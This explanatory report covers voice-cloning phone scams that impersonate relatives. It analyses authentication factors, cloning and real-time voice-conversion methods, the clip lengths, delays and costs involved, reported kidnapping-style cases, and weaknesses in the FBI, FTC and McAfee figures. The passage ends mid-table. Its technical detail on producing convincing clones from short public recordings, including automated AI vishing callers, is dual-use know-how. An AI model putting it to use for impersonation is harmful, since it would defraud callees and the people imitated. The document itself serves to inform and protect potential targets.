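# Voice-cloning impersonation of friends and relatives: how the scams work and which proofs of identity resist them

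## What the scam is and what a person on the phone can check

Voice-cloning impersonation is a kind of telephone fraud in which the caller uses synthetic speech to pass as someone the target knows. Software produces the speech from a short recording of the real person. The caller then asks for money, a login code, an identity number (such as a US Social Security number) or some other favour. The version that makes the news is the fake family emergency. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports one such case. Other callers invent no emergency and simply make a request that a sister or an old friend might reasonably make.

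The scam has three parties. The impostor makes the call and may be a human or an automated system that holds the conversation by itself. The callee answers and hears the request. The person imitated is the friend, relative or colleague whose voice the impostor has copied, and who usually does not know about the call. The copy is a voice clone, and the sample of real speech used to make it is the reference recording. Someone other than the callee may bear the loss, such as a son whose mother reads out a code that opens his account.

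Most phone scams don't involve anyone the callee knows. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study that staged the cloned-voice scam with seven pairs of relatives or friends, describes the usual scam call as a pre-recorded message in a generic voice from an unfamiliar number. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026), a study of software that detects phone scams from speech, includes a typical transcript of a stranger's call. An "Officer Johnson" of the US Social Security Administration reports suspicious activity, claims that the agency has suspended the callee's Social Security number, and asks for the number to reactivate it. The callee asks how to trust the call and requests an official number to call back. The callee has never heard Officer Johnson's voice before and can judge only his story. A callee who hears her brother's voice already believes she knows who is calling, and may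 never question the story.

Attackers can also use cloned voices to fool machines. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) treats a voice as an authentication factor when a bank authorises transfers by voice call, and as a trust signal when an employee obeys instructions because he recognised his boss. A bank's voice-recognition software scores how closely the caller matches a voiceprint, a stored numerical description of the customer's voice. The bank's engineers can make the comparison stricter or require a second proof from every customer, whereas a person who gets a call at home has no score or procedure to rely on.

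### Dana's call

Suppose Dana gets a call that shows her brother's number, and she hears his voice. He says he is filling in a form that names her as his emergency contact, and he asks for her Social Security number. The example is deliberately ordinary, with nobody in jail and no money changing hands. The caller might really be her brother, but an impostor with a good voice clone and a faked caller ID would look and sound the same to Dana.

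Engineers who design login systems would call the man on the phone the claimant, because he says he is a certain person, and Dana the verifier, because she has to confirm it. When people call their bank, they are the claimant and answer the security questions. The man's request confuses these roles because Dana is the one reading out personal details. She may feel that her own identity is in question, when she needs to check his claim to be her brother.

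### What Dana can check

Evidence that someone is who they claim to be is usually sorted into three kinds, called authentication factors: something the person knows, such as a password; something the person has, such as a key or a phone; and something the person is, such as a fingerprint. Two pieces of evidence of the same kind count as only one factor. *Digital Identity Model*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a PIN and a password, which are both "something you know". These categories fit a phone call only roughly, but they help to show where each piece of Dana's evidence could fail.

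As proof of identity, her brother's voice falls under "something you are". *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the NIST rules for logging in to US government services, allows biometrics (the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour) only together with a physical device, and forbids voice comparison altogether. One of its general objections to biometrics is that the traits they rely on aren't secret, since anyone can photograph a face or record a voice without permission. The rules were written for machines, but this objection also applies to Dana recognising her brother by ear.

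The other objection is that the standard measure of accuracy leaves out deliberate imitation. A system's false match rate is the share of comparisons in which it accepts the wrong person, and the guidelines require one in 10,000 or better. Testers measure this rate with "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger and don't try to imitate anybody. Dana may never have mistaken a stranger for her brother in thirty years of phone calls, but none of those strangers was trying to sound like him.

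The number on the screen is only indirect evidence of something he has, his phone, because Dana sees the digits and not the phone itself. Caller ID spoofing makes a false number or name appear on the callee's phone, so his number can appear when the call comes from a different phone. Even a roughly right number may help an impostor. In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson had callers pose as university offices and ring students from a real campus line. The line belonged to none of those offices, but it shared their area code and three-digit prefix, and the researchers assumed that this would satisfy many students. They did not test the assumption by calling from other numbers.

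A codeword is something the caller knows, a secret word or phrase agreed in advance to prove identity on a call. Of the proofs a caller can give by voice, it comes closest to meeting NIST's requirement that every authenticator contain a secret. Like a password, it is the same each time, so anyone who hears it once can repeat it. Dana can use one only if she and her brother chose it before the call. Facts about the family are also something her brother knows, but cousins, old classmates and readers of his social media pages may know them too.

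Dana will also weigh the setting, meaning everything around the voice and the number, such as the hour, the background noise, and whether her brother has just changed jobs and might plausibly be filling in forms. None of the three factors covers the setting, and none of it has to be secret. Much of it comes from the pretext, the invented situation that makes the request seem reasonable, and the impostor can choose one that fits what he has learned about the family. The setting can still count against him, because a form may well ask for an emergency contact's name and phone number but is unlikely to need Dana's Social Security number.

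Finally, she can hang up and contact her brother through a second channel. The simplest is a call-back to the number she has always had for him, but she could also send him a message or ask his wife. She then no longer has to decide whether the caller's evidence is genuine, because she is asking her brother himself. The check works only if she can reach him and the second channel is secure. Temoshok and colleagues currently classify one authentication method as "restricted", the use of the public telephone network to confirm a login through a separate channel. An agency that relies on it must warn users of the risk, offer them an alternative and plan for a time when the method is no longer acceptable. Dana's call-back would use that same network, although she would have placed the call herself.

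### Why the number is worth stealing

Dana's Social Security number identifies her, but it doesn't prove that the person quoting it is Dana, and problems arise when institutions treat it as proof. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Securing Americans’ Identities* (2018) was a hearing on the number's use as "both an identifier and authenticator". *Testimony by Sean Brune* (2023) gave the view of the Social Security Administration, where Brune was chief information officer, that the number "never was – and never will be – evidence of someone’s identity". The agency designed it so that employers could report each worker's earnings correctly. A 1943 executive order spread the number to other federal record systems, the tax authority adopted it in 1962, and banks, hospitals and credit bureaus followed.

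*Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to US government services, describes in-person checks that still force people to speak their Social Security numbers aloud.

The Social Security Administration runs more than two billion automated checks a year for employers, lenders and other agencies. As Brune explained, each check establishes only that the name, number and any other details presented match the combination on file, not who is presenting them. *Social Security Numbers* (2007), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists the key items for identity theft as the number, the name and the date of birth. An impostor who has studied Dana's family closely enough to play her brother probably has her name and birthday already. If he also gets her Social Security number, he can pass as Dana wherever a matching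 record is enough. Thieves have used stolen numbers to obtain credit, benefits and jobs, and to hide their identities while committing other crimes, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Role in Combatting Identity Fraud* (2023).

A Social Security number also stays useful to an impostor longer than the other things impostors ask for. A login code typically expires within minutes. If Dana sent money, it would show in her account, and she would mention it the next time she spoke to her brother. A Social Security number stays the same for decades, and SC Media's *GAO warns SSA's cyber lapses threaten public trust* groups it with dates of birth as data that is hard to change. If Dana gave hers away, she would see no immediate sign of a theft. Brune noted that thieves may choose children's numbers because years can pass before anyone notices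 the misuse. An adult who checks her credit record should find out sooner, though she would have little reason to connect a strange loan with a form her brother once asked about.

A thief may not need to call Dana to get her Social Security number. A speaker at a 2023 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives counted more than 1,100 data breaches in 2022 that included Social Security numbers, and Brune conceded that any given number is probably no longer secret. This makes a carefully staged call for one number a less attractive crime than a call for money. But Dana's number may not have leaked, and an impostor who has already cloned the brother's voice can ask for it with little extra effort. She can check the caller in the same ways whether he wants the number or a bank transfer.

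### How to read a success rate

Success rates for these calls are hard to compare across studies because researchers may count the share of attempts that worked or the share of targets, and the choice can change the figure a good deal. In the study by Harris and colleagues, 234 students signed up. The callers dropped 48 who had not answered after five tries, reached the other 186, and got the requested item from 58. That is 31% of the students they reached and 25% of those who signed up. The rate per call, including unanswered calls, would be lower still.

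The success rate depended far more on the item requested than on the choice of denominator. Callers got an email address from 33 of the 44 students they asked for one, but a Social Security number from only one of 58. One success in 58 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between almost zero and about 9%, so the result shows that students guard the number, but not precisely how well. Unlike Dana, the students knew that a scam call would come within three months and were talking to strangers.

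A success rate that loses money for a human caller can still be profitable for an AI voice system. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human caller on US wages would lose about $27 an hour at this kind of fraud, while the better AI voice systems would earn $1 to $3 an hour before the cost of building the tool. Success per attempt is therefore the figure to use when assessing the threat as a whole. Dana has already answered the phone, so the success rate among people reached is more relevant to her.

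The same team surveyed 4,100 US adults, who each heard a recording or read a transcript of one scam and said whether they would comply. The highest figure, 36.1%, came from a cloned voice playing a sister in distress. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the team's own summary, gives this as the share who answered either "yes" or "unsure". The figure measures stated willingness, and some of those people would have refused on a real call. It could also be too low, because people rating a recording of a stranger's sister are under none of the pressure that their own sister's voice would create.

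For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), researchers built an automated caller and had it phone 240 participants, who each played a company secretary holding made-up data. In the first group, told only to act professionally, 46 of 60 gave the data away. The rate fell in later groups as the instructions to protect the data became more explicit. Of the 116 participants who withheld the data, 48 did so by putting the caller off and starting a call-back. Unlike survey respondents, the participants spoke with the impostor and made a decision, but they had less to lose than the targets of a real scam because the company was imaginary.

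The study design closest to Dana's situation is a live call in the cloned voice of someone the callee knows, from a number she trusts. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* used this design with seven pairs, so each callee's decision to comply or refuse changes the success rate by 14 percentage points.

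## How a voice is cloned and used in a call

A voice-cloning program uses a recording of Dana's brother to work out what his voice sounds like, then produces new speech with the same qualities instead of rearranging the recorded words. A scammer can therefore use the clone to ask for a Social Security number even if her brother was never recorded saying those words.

### From a recording to a new sentence

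Cloning usually starts with a speaker encoder, a neural network that converts speech into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers describing the voice. Developers train the encoder on many people's recordings until recordings of the same person give more similar lists than recordings of different people. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, describe an open cloning model whose encoder produces 192 numbers for any voice. They can make a voice sound older, or change its texture, by shifting these numbers in a particular direction.

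Software compares two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between them. The cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. *From One Stolen Utterance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on voice-recognition programs that work this way. The programs' voiceprints are speaker embeddings computed from about 30 seconds of speech, so the cloning software copies much the same description of a voice that the recognition software checks.

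The system then generates speech that fits the embedding. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, divide a text-to-speech system into three parts. Text analysis works out how to pronounce the words, including numbers and abbreviations. An acoustic model predicts the prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of the sentence) and the timbre (the quality that distinguishes two people saying the same word at the same pitch). A vocoder turns these predictions into a sound wave. In a cloning system, the embedding usually goes into the acoustic model as an extra input, so each prediction depends on both the words and the voice. Engineers call this "conditioning" on the embedding.

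In many recent systems, an audio codec, a program that compresses sound, converts speech into a sequence of codes from a fixed list. A model then predicts the next codes from the text, the voice and the codes so far, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The ZONOS3-Mini codec uses 15 frames a second and ten codes per frame. Each code is one of 4,096 possibilities and takes 12 bits, so a second of speech needs 15 × 10 × 12 = 1,800 bits, compared with about 700,000 for an uncompressed mono recording of CD quality. Because there is so little to predict, a fairly small model can generate speech in real time.

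An embedding is only a summary of the voice. Some systems also accept the reference recording, often with a transcript, and generate new speech as though continuing it. Clark and colleagues note that a raw clip carries prosody and recording conditions as well as the speaker's identity, so an echo in the kitchen where Dana's brother filmed a video could turn up in the clone. On everyday recordings, their clones from raw clips scored 58 for similarity to the speaker (cosine similarity times 100), and their clones from embeddings scored 77.

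Researchers disagree about which method better copies a person's manner of speaking. In *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2026) writes that a clip with its transcript preserves prosody better than an embedding. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with the same model on audiobook readings, meetings, acted emotional dialogue and air-traffic radio. The embedding came closer to the real speaker's prosody in all four, while the clip came closer in timbre when the recording was clean. With the clip method, when a three-word transcript contained one wrong word, about 65% of the outputs showed signs of repeated, skipped or invented words.

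### Typed text or the impostor's own speech

Text-to-speech takes its words from a keyboard. Voice conversion takes them from the impostor's mouth and re-creates his speech in the other person's voice.

Text-to-speech suits a voicemail, because the impostor can generate the message several times and leave the best version. He can also prepare lines for a live call, but if Dana asks something unexpected, he has to type an answer while she waits. Typing a sentence takes several seconds, while the smaller version of Qwen3-TTS produces its first sound after 97 milliseconds. A language model can write the replies so he doesn't have to type.

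Voice conversion suits live conversation because the impostor simply talks, so he can interrupt, hesitate and answer at once. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts speech as it arrives into the voice of someone absent from its training data. The system compresses a short piece of the speaker's audio and alters the compressed version using two descriptions of the target voice, an embedding and a more detailed record of how the voice sounds from moment to moment. It then decodes the result back into sound. To teach the system to change the voice but keep the words, the developers trained it on pairs of recordings of the same sentence in two voices, one real and one generated by an older conversion program.

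The system has to collect 240 milliseconds of audio before it can produce any output, and the computation takes another 58 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card. The total delay is about 0.3 seconds, plus whatever the phone network adds. Fifteen listeners rated how closely the converted English speech resembled the target speaker, and the average was 3.98 on a scale where 5 meant an identical speaker.

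With conversion, unlike text-to-speech, the impostor's own way of talking can come through. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) explain in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* that conversion programs typically transfer timbre and average prosody but do not reliably transfer accent. An impostor from another part of the country might sound like Dana's brother but with the wrong vowels. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, three text-to-speech tools fooled voice-recognition software more often than two conversion tools did. Those conversion tools were older than X-VC, so the gap may since have narrowed.

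### How much speech, how quickly and at what price

The earliest cloning systems joined fragments of recorded speech, and Sun and colleagues note that every new voice required a large new database. Neural networks reduced the amount of speech needed. A developer could take a model trained on many voices and train it further on one person's recordings, a step called fine-tuning. This could still take a lot of speech. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on one to three hours of speech from each speaker.

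Zero-shot cloning needs no extra training on the new voice. The model has already learned from thousands of voices how speech varies between speakers, so it can imitate a new one from just an embedding or a clip of it. Researchers had such tools by 2021, when Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, in *Hello, It's Me*, studied an attacker with less than five minutes of the victim's speech. One of the two systems they chose needed only five seconds. Quality was a larger obstacle than the amount of speech, as many of the published systems they tried did poorly on voices outside their training data.

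Four years later, Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who had a single clip of under 15 seconds and no way to adjust the result. They used five ready-made tools to clone 7,200 speakers, most of whom were not in the tools' training data. They also varied the length of the clip and measured how often voice-recognition software accepted the clone as the real person. The software accepted 65% of clones made from five-second clips, 80% from 15-second clips and 85% from 30-second clips. The source recordings were audiobook readings, which are cleaner than most of what people post online, and the software's acceptance of a clone is weak evidence that it would convince a relative.

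By 2026 developers such as the Qwen Team were advertising voice cloning from three seconds of speech, although a longer clip still helps. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, found that 20 to 30 seconds worked best in a Turkish system for telephone assistants. Fine-tuning has also become quick. In the same study, about two minutes of training on one speaker raised similarity well above what a clip alone achieved. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a lighter method that adjusts only the embedding and leaves the model unchanged. If Dana's brother hosts a podcast, an impostor can therefore make a better clone of him than of someone who has posted one short video.

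Delay depends mostly on the hardware. ZONOS3-Mini produces its first sound 85 milliseconds after a request on a data-centre processor, within 450 milliseconds on a MacBook Air and within 800 on a Pixel 9 phone. The laptop and phone then generate speech at least as fast as a person would speak it. A compressed copy of the main model is 0.66 gigabytes. In a comparison on four languages, its clones matched the speaker about as closely as those of the leading paid services.

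Generating the cloned speech is now a minor part of the cost of a scam. Wang and colleagues paid a commercial service, ElevenLabs, roughly $5 for 30 minutes of audio. At that rate, a six-minute call in which the clone speaks half the time would cost about 50 cents. Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS3-Mini are free to download, and an impostor who runs one on his own computer avoids any consent check a commercial service might impose.

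### Where the recordings come from

Fifteen seconds of speech is about forty words, and many people have published far more than that. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who takes audio from a social media video or records the victim during a presentation or an online meeting. Wenger and colleagues add that an attacker could secretly record the victim in a public place or, if they know the victim personally, use private media. A cousin or former partner of Dana's brother, for example, may have years of his voice messages.

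Noise once limited which recordings were useful for cloning a voice. Wang and colleagues added noise to clean clips before cloning them. Voice-recognition software accepted under 4% of the clones when the noise was as loud as the speech, 58% when the speech was 20 decibels louder, and 80% when it was 30 decibels louder, roughly the conditions of a quiet office. Their tools had no special way to handle noise, and the researchers warn that an attacker could first clean up a poor recording with other software.

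Newer models do some of this work themselves. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports tests on noisy, echoing and unclear real-life recordings, without a separate noise-removal step. The model's clones scored between 74 and 77 for similarity to the speaker, whereas those of Qwen3-TTS, released half a year earlier, scored between 63 and 71. A posted video of a noisy birthday party is therefore no longer safe from cloning, and for most people it is too late to withdraw everything they have posted.

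### What the phone line hides

A conventional phone call carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. ZONOS3-Mini generates sound up to about 22,000 hertz, so the phone network discards most of the range in which a flaw in the cloned voice might show. Compression by phone networks and messaging apps removes more detail, and background noise covers some of the rest.

These losses affect the clone too. *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of cloning systems, compared cloned speech before and after compression and phone transmission, and found that the processing distorted every system's output and made it less intelligible. But the line would also distort her brother's real voice, so Dana has no reason to find a dull or crackly voice suspicious. A study announced by the Acoustical Society of America (2026) found that voice clones were easier to understand in noise than the people they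 copied, though the two researchers could not explain why. A bad line could therefore hide flaws in the clone without making the request hard to follow.

Phone audio also loses evidence that detection software could use. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) compares 36 acoustic measurements of real and fake speech. Of these, 33 differed by more than chance, but only four differed by a wide margin, all of them describing the first formant, the lowest main resonance of the vocal tract. The error rate using those four stayed nearly constant across seven transmission and compression conditions, while the full set became unstable on narrow-band phone audio. Baroudi and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf detector on air-traffic radio, a rougher channel than the phone, and it labelled 99% of the genuine recordings as fake.

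The same team played three listeners pairs of recordings, one real and one a clone speaking the same words, and asked them to pick the real one. Even the best system's clones passed as real in only about a third of the rounds. To explain their choices, all three listeners mentioned background and channel sounds that occurred only in the real recordings, and two mentioned breathing and microphone noise. Dana can't rely on these cues, because a phone may filter such quiet sounds out of a genuine call. The listeners also noticed that clones kept a steady pace, while real speakers sped up and slowed down. Phone transmission leaves pace largely intact, so Dana might still hear an oddly even rhythm, but she would have no genuine recording of the same sentence to compare it with.

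### What the clone leaves out

A high similarity score doesn't mean that the clone talks like the person. In Clark and colleagues' tests, the clones scored 81 on average, while genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 74. This is probably because people sound a little different in each recording, whereas the clone stays close to the one clip it came from.

Sun and colleagues trace part of the difference to training. Developers train models to minimise average error, which pulls the output towards the typical speaker and away from an individual's traits. A clone may pronounce common words consistently but slip into a different accent on a rare one. Creaky or breathy voice, or a habit of drawing out the last syllable of a phrase, can mark where someone comes from and who they are, but few systems model these traits explicitly.

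Emotion is even harder to clone. In Baroudi and colleagues' tests, the acted emotional dialogue had the lowest scores for pitch and prosody, and two of the three listeners found its clones flatter than the real speakers. This matters more for a fake kidnapping than for Dana's call. A brother filling in a form can sound slightly bored, but a sister in distress has to sound terrified, and a few seconds of cheerful video contain little that helps the software produce that. Clark and colleagues have begun to add controls that change the emotion of a whole sentence or a single word, so this weakness may not last.

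The embedding describes the sound of Dana's brother's voice and contains nothing he knows, such as his nickname for her or the quarrel they had at Christmas. The impostor or a language model he uses chooses the words for text-to-speech, while voice conversion requires him to supply the pauses and laughs as well. If Dana asks how their mother's operation went, the software can give an answer in her brother's voice, but the impostor has to know that there was an operation.

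## Reported cases and how common the scam is

In the best-known cases, the impostor fakes a family emergency. A mother answers the phone and hears what sounds like her child crying. After a few words, a man takes over and asks for money.

### Three calls

Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Scottsdale, Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 about a scam call she had received. Gizmodo dates the call to 20 January that year, when her husband and her 15-year-old daughter Brianna were away for a ski race. DeStefano didn't recognise the number and almost didn't answer, but "unknown calls can often be a hospital or a doctor", she told the senators, according to Courthouse News. She heard a girl sobbing "Mom I messed up", as WPXI (2023) quotes her testimony. A man then said he had kidnapped Brianna and demanded $1 million, which he later lowered to $50,000, according to Inside Edition's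 *Mom Testifies AI Kidnapping Scam Used Her Daughter’s Voice* (2023). DeStefano reached her daughter before paying anything.

In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered a call from someone she believed was her daughter, crying and hysterical. The caller said she had been texting while driving and had been in an accident involving a pregnant woman. Brightwell paid $15,000 for what she thought was bond.

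Local reports differ on what number appeared on the Dover woman's phone. It looked like her daughter's, according to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025). In FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the caller, posing as the daughter, said the authorities had taken her phone and she was using a different one. The impostors probably faked the caller ID if WFLA is right, but they wouldn't have needed to if FOX 13 is.

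The third account comes from written testimony to the US Senate's aging committee in July 2026. Del Mastro (2026) answered a call from a number with no name attached, and a man asked who she was. He said he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Then he put a crying, panicking voice on the line, and it apologized to Del Mastro. "IT WAS HER VOICE", Del Mastro wrote. The man claimed that the daughter had witnessed a cocaine deal and that his boss, a Mexican cartel leader, had told him to take her. He wanted $20,000. Del Mastro dressed and left the house with the man still on the line, mouthing the news to her husband, who had no idea where she was going.

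### How anyone knows it was a clone

In each case the main evidence for a clone is that the mother recognised the voice. People rarely record incoming calls, so there is usually no audio to examine afterwards. CBN reported that the police told DeStefano the call was most likely a prank and declined to investigate because there had been no kidnapping and no money had changed hands. Five months later the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) described her as a "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam".

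This kind of fraud is older than voice cloning. *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), a report by the security-software company McAfee, treats the cloned call as an update of the "grandparent" scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. The "Hi Mom" scam does the same by text message, and on WhatsApp alone it cost people in Britain £1.5 million in four months of 2022.

McAfee also argues that an impostor may not need a near-perfect copy, because people tend to accept that a voice belongs to the relative the caller claims to be. If so, a stranger sobbing on the phone can fool a relative without cloning a voice. A mother fooled this way will say afterwards that she heard her daughter's voice, just as she would if it had been cloned. Testimony to senators leaves out mothers who heard a stranger's voice and hung up.

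Some details of the three calls are evidence against cloning. All three voices were crying, and strong emotion is among the hardest things to clone. When McAfee's researchers tried cloning tools in April 2023, some conveyed it poorly. DeStefano also remembered "multiple back-and-forths" with the voice, which would have required live voice conversion or a person who could pass for a tearful teenager. Del Mastro's caller began by asking who had picked up, which is odd for someone who had already found a recording of her daughter, though he may only have been checking that he had the right person. His question about panic attacks may have been a guess, and it would also have given her a reason to overlook anything strange in the voice.

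Other evidence makes a clone plausible. In the same tests, McAfee's researchers used a free tool to copy a colleague's voice from three or four seconds of speech, and they considered the result convincing. By the time of Brightwell's call two years later, the tools had improved and a short clip from social media could be enough. Proving that a particular call used a cloned voice would require a recording of it, the impostor's computer or a confession. Even a recording might not be conclusive, because detection software can perform badly on poor audio.

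Public records seldom preserve this uncertainty. *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, classes Brightwell's loss as direct harm from AI because a news article "explicitly states" that the scammers cloned the voice. The article was repeating what Brightwell believed. The AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* entry is more careful and uses "reportedly" and "purportedly". Incident counts from either collection rest largely on victims' inferences that a voice was cloned.

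### When the caller wants information

It is hard to find a documented case in which scammers used the cloned voice of a friend or relative to obtain an identity number or a login code. Ramsey's *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* describes the nearest case, a British fraud, based on a warning by National Trading Standards, a consumer-protection body. Strangers phone older people on the pretext of a "lifestyle survey", clone the victim's own voice, and use the clone to set up direct debits.

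The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such calls don't happen. Brightwell knew she had lost $15,000 and could tell a television station, whereas someone in Dana's position would probably report a later identity theft without mentioning the call. Still, no public evidence shows that impostors use relatives' cloned voices this way, so Dana's call remains hypothetical, though existing tools make it possible.

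### What the official figures count

In April 2026 the FBI published its first figures on crime involving AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints filed with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) during 2025.

| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
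| of these, investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million |
| of these, extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| of these, confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19 million |
| "Distress" scams with a cloned voice | not given | over $5 million |

About 70% of the $893 million is investment fraud, in which criminals use AI for things like fake celebrity endorsements. Scams that clone the voice of a relative in distress account for just over $5 million, or about 0.6%, though journalists often quote the full total beside a story about a daughter's cloned voice. If every victim had lost as much as Brightwell, the $5 million would mean about 330 victims in a year.

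The $5 million could be too high or too low. A complaint counts as "AI related" if it mentions AI, so the total includes losses from victims who wrongly assume that a crying stranger was a clone, but misses those from victims of real clones who never suspect it. The FBI thinks many people don't realise that a scam involved AI, at least in investment fraud.

Its categories also split the scam, because each complaint gets a single crime type. Brightwell's case fits confidence and romance fraud, which covers anyone who trusts a supposed relative, friend or lover and sends money, valuables or personal information. DeStefano's and Del Mastro's calls fit extortion, which includes threats of physical harm, though most extortion complaints concern threats to publish sexual images. The $5 million may therefore leave out fake kidnappings. Dana's call would count as confidence and romance fraud with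 a loss of zero.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has larger totals but less detail. The FTC (2026) announced that people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 amount. Nearly $1 billion of that went to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as the government. The remaining $1.6 billion or so includes losses to romance scams and to people posing as relatives, and the announcement has no separate figure for relatives or for scams that used AI. In a report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) lists impersonation of family and friends as a type of fraud and notes that older victims most often paid by gift card, but it gives no total. The FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

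Most victims complain to neither agency. The FTC cites a study that compared the customer lists from nine of its own fraud cases with the complaints on file. About 2% of customers had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. If the 6.7% rate held for distress scams, the FBI's $5 million would imply about $75 million in actual losses. Nobody has measured the rate for this scam, though, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The FTC estimates that all US fraud losses in 2024 totaled between $31 billion and $196 billion, depending mainly on how many people with large losses it assumes report them.

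### The McAfee survey

Articles on voice cloning often state that one person in ten has received a cloned message and that 77% of those people lost money. Both numbers come from the McAfee report, for which the market-research company MSI-ACI surveyed 7,054 adults online between 13 and 19 April 2023, about 1,000 in each of seven countries. The company invited people by email and asked whether they or someone they knew had "experienced an AI Voice Scam". One in ten said it had happened to them. The share was 14% in the United States and ranged from 3% in Japan to 20% in India.

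Respondents to McAfee's survey had no better way than DeStefano of knowing that a voice was a clone, and 70% said they couldn't tell a cloned voicemail from a real one or weren't sure they could. Someone who had received an ordinary grandparent-scam call might reasonably have reported a cloned-voice scam, especially since the technique was in the news that week. One of McAfee's footnotes links to a *New York Post* story, dated the day before the survey opened, about a $1 million kidnapping call that used a teenager's cloned voice.

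McAfee also chose its examples loosely. Under a heading about people "who have experienced an AI voice scam", it reprinted reader comments from an FTC web page, including one from a man who never mentioned that the voice resembled anyone's. He wrote that he had received the call twice and had asked when the caller last spoke to grandma. The caller said two weeks ago, although she had died years before.

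The American result also looks far too large. Fourteen per cent of US adults is more than 35 million people, yet McAfee describes the scam as a threat that emerged in the first months of 2023. If 77% of them had lost money and only 2% of those had complained to an agency, there would still be over half a million complaints about this one scam. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in any way in all of 2025.

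McAfee gives 77% as the share of "all victims" who lost money but doesn't define a victim, and people who recognised the scam and hung up may not have counted themselves. Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* presented the figure as the share of people who "received" such a call and lost money, which makes most calls look successful. By contrast, Quartz (2026) reported that about four in five of the roughly one million reports of imposter scams of all kinds made to the FTC in 2025 involved no loss, and that the median loss was $700. People who escape a scam may be more willing to report it than those who paid, so the FTC data could overstate the share who lose nothing, but a 77% loss rate among everyone who gets the call is very unlikely.

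The finer breakdowns are based on very few people. McAfee reports that 11% of American victims lost between $5,000 and $15,000. If those victims are the 14% of 1,009 Americans who said it had happened to them, 11% is about 16 people.

McAfee sells protection against identity theft, and its report recommends identity-monitoring services and links to the company's own. The company therefore had a reason to choose a broad question and little reason to ask how respondents knew a voice was cloned, though this doesn't make the answers false. The survey is reasonable evidence that by spring 2023 many people believed a cloned voice had called them or someone they knew, but it doesn't show how many were right.

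## Why people comply: the story, the request and the pressure

Sharon Brightwell thought she recognised her daughter's voice and believed the story about the car accident, and nobody can tell how much each contributed to her decision to pay. Researchers can get closer to an answer by varying the story or the request while always using a stranger's voice.

### The parts of a call

Harris and colleagues divide a scam call into a pretext, an "elicitation" and a request. The pretext includes the caller's false identity and his reason for calling. Elicitation is their word for emotional pressure. The caller either frightens the person he calls or builds a rapport with her, often by asking for help, so that she is in the right mood for the request.

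In Brightwell's call, the accident was the pretext, the bond money was the request and the sobbing was the pressure. In Dana's call, the pretext is a form that needs an emergency contact, the request is for her Social Security number, and there is hardly any pressure beyond her wish to help her brother. A cloned voice makes the listener think she knows who is calling, so the pretext only has to explain the request.

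*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), a study of 102,054 reports that consumers filed with the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker, notes that scammers can reuse a story that works, with small changes, on new people and in new places. They also don't combine persuasion techniques at random. The grandparent scam has lasted for years through this kind of reuse. An impostor could also use the form story from Dana's call on many families and change only the voice, even though it looks more like a one-off. Almost anyone might name a sister as an emergency contact.

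### Twenty-seven scripts

The students whom Harris and colleagues had warned of a scam call were undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, who took part for a $15 gift card. Reading from scripts, the callers claimed to be from the registrar's, parking or IT office and asked to confirm the student's name. They then applied one of three kinds of pressure and asked for one of three items, both tailored to the office. This made 27 scripts, with about seven calls for each.

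A call succeeded only if the student gave the item. It failed if the student hung up or asked questions that forced the caller well away from the script. A real scammer would have improvised an answer, so the experiment may understate what a skilled caller could achieve.

The overall success rate of 31% combines very different results for the six items.

| Item requested | Students asked | Students who gave it |
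|---|---|---|
| Email address | 44 | 33 (75%) |
| Postal address | 33 | 17 (52%) |
| Computer's IP address | 18 | 4 (22%) |
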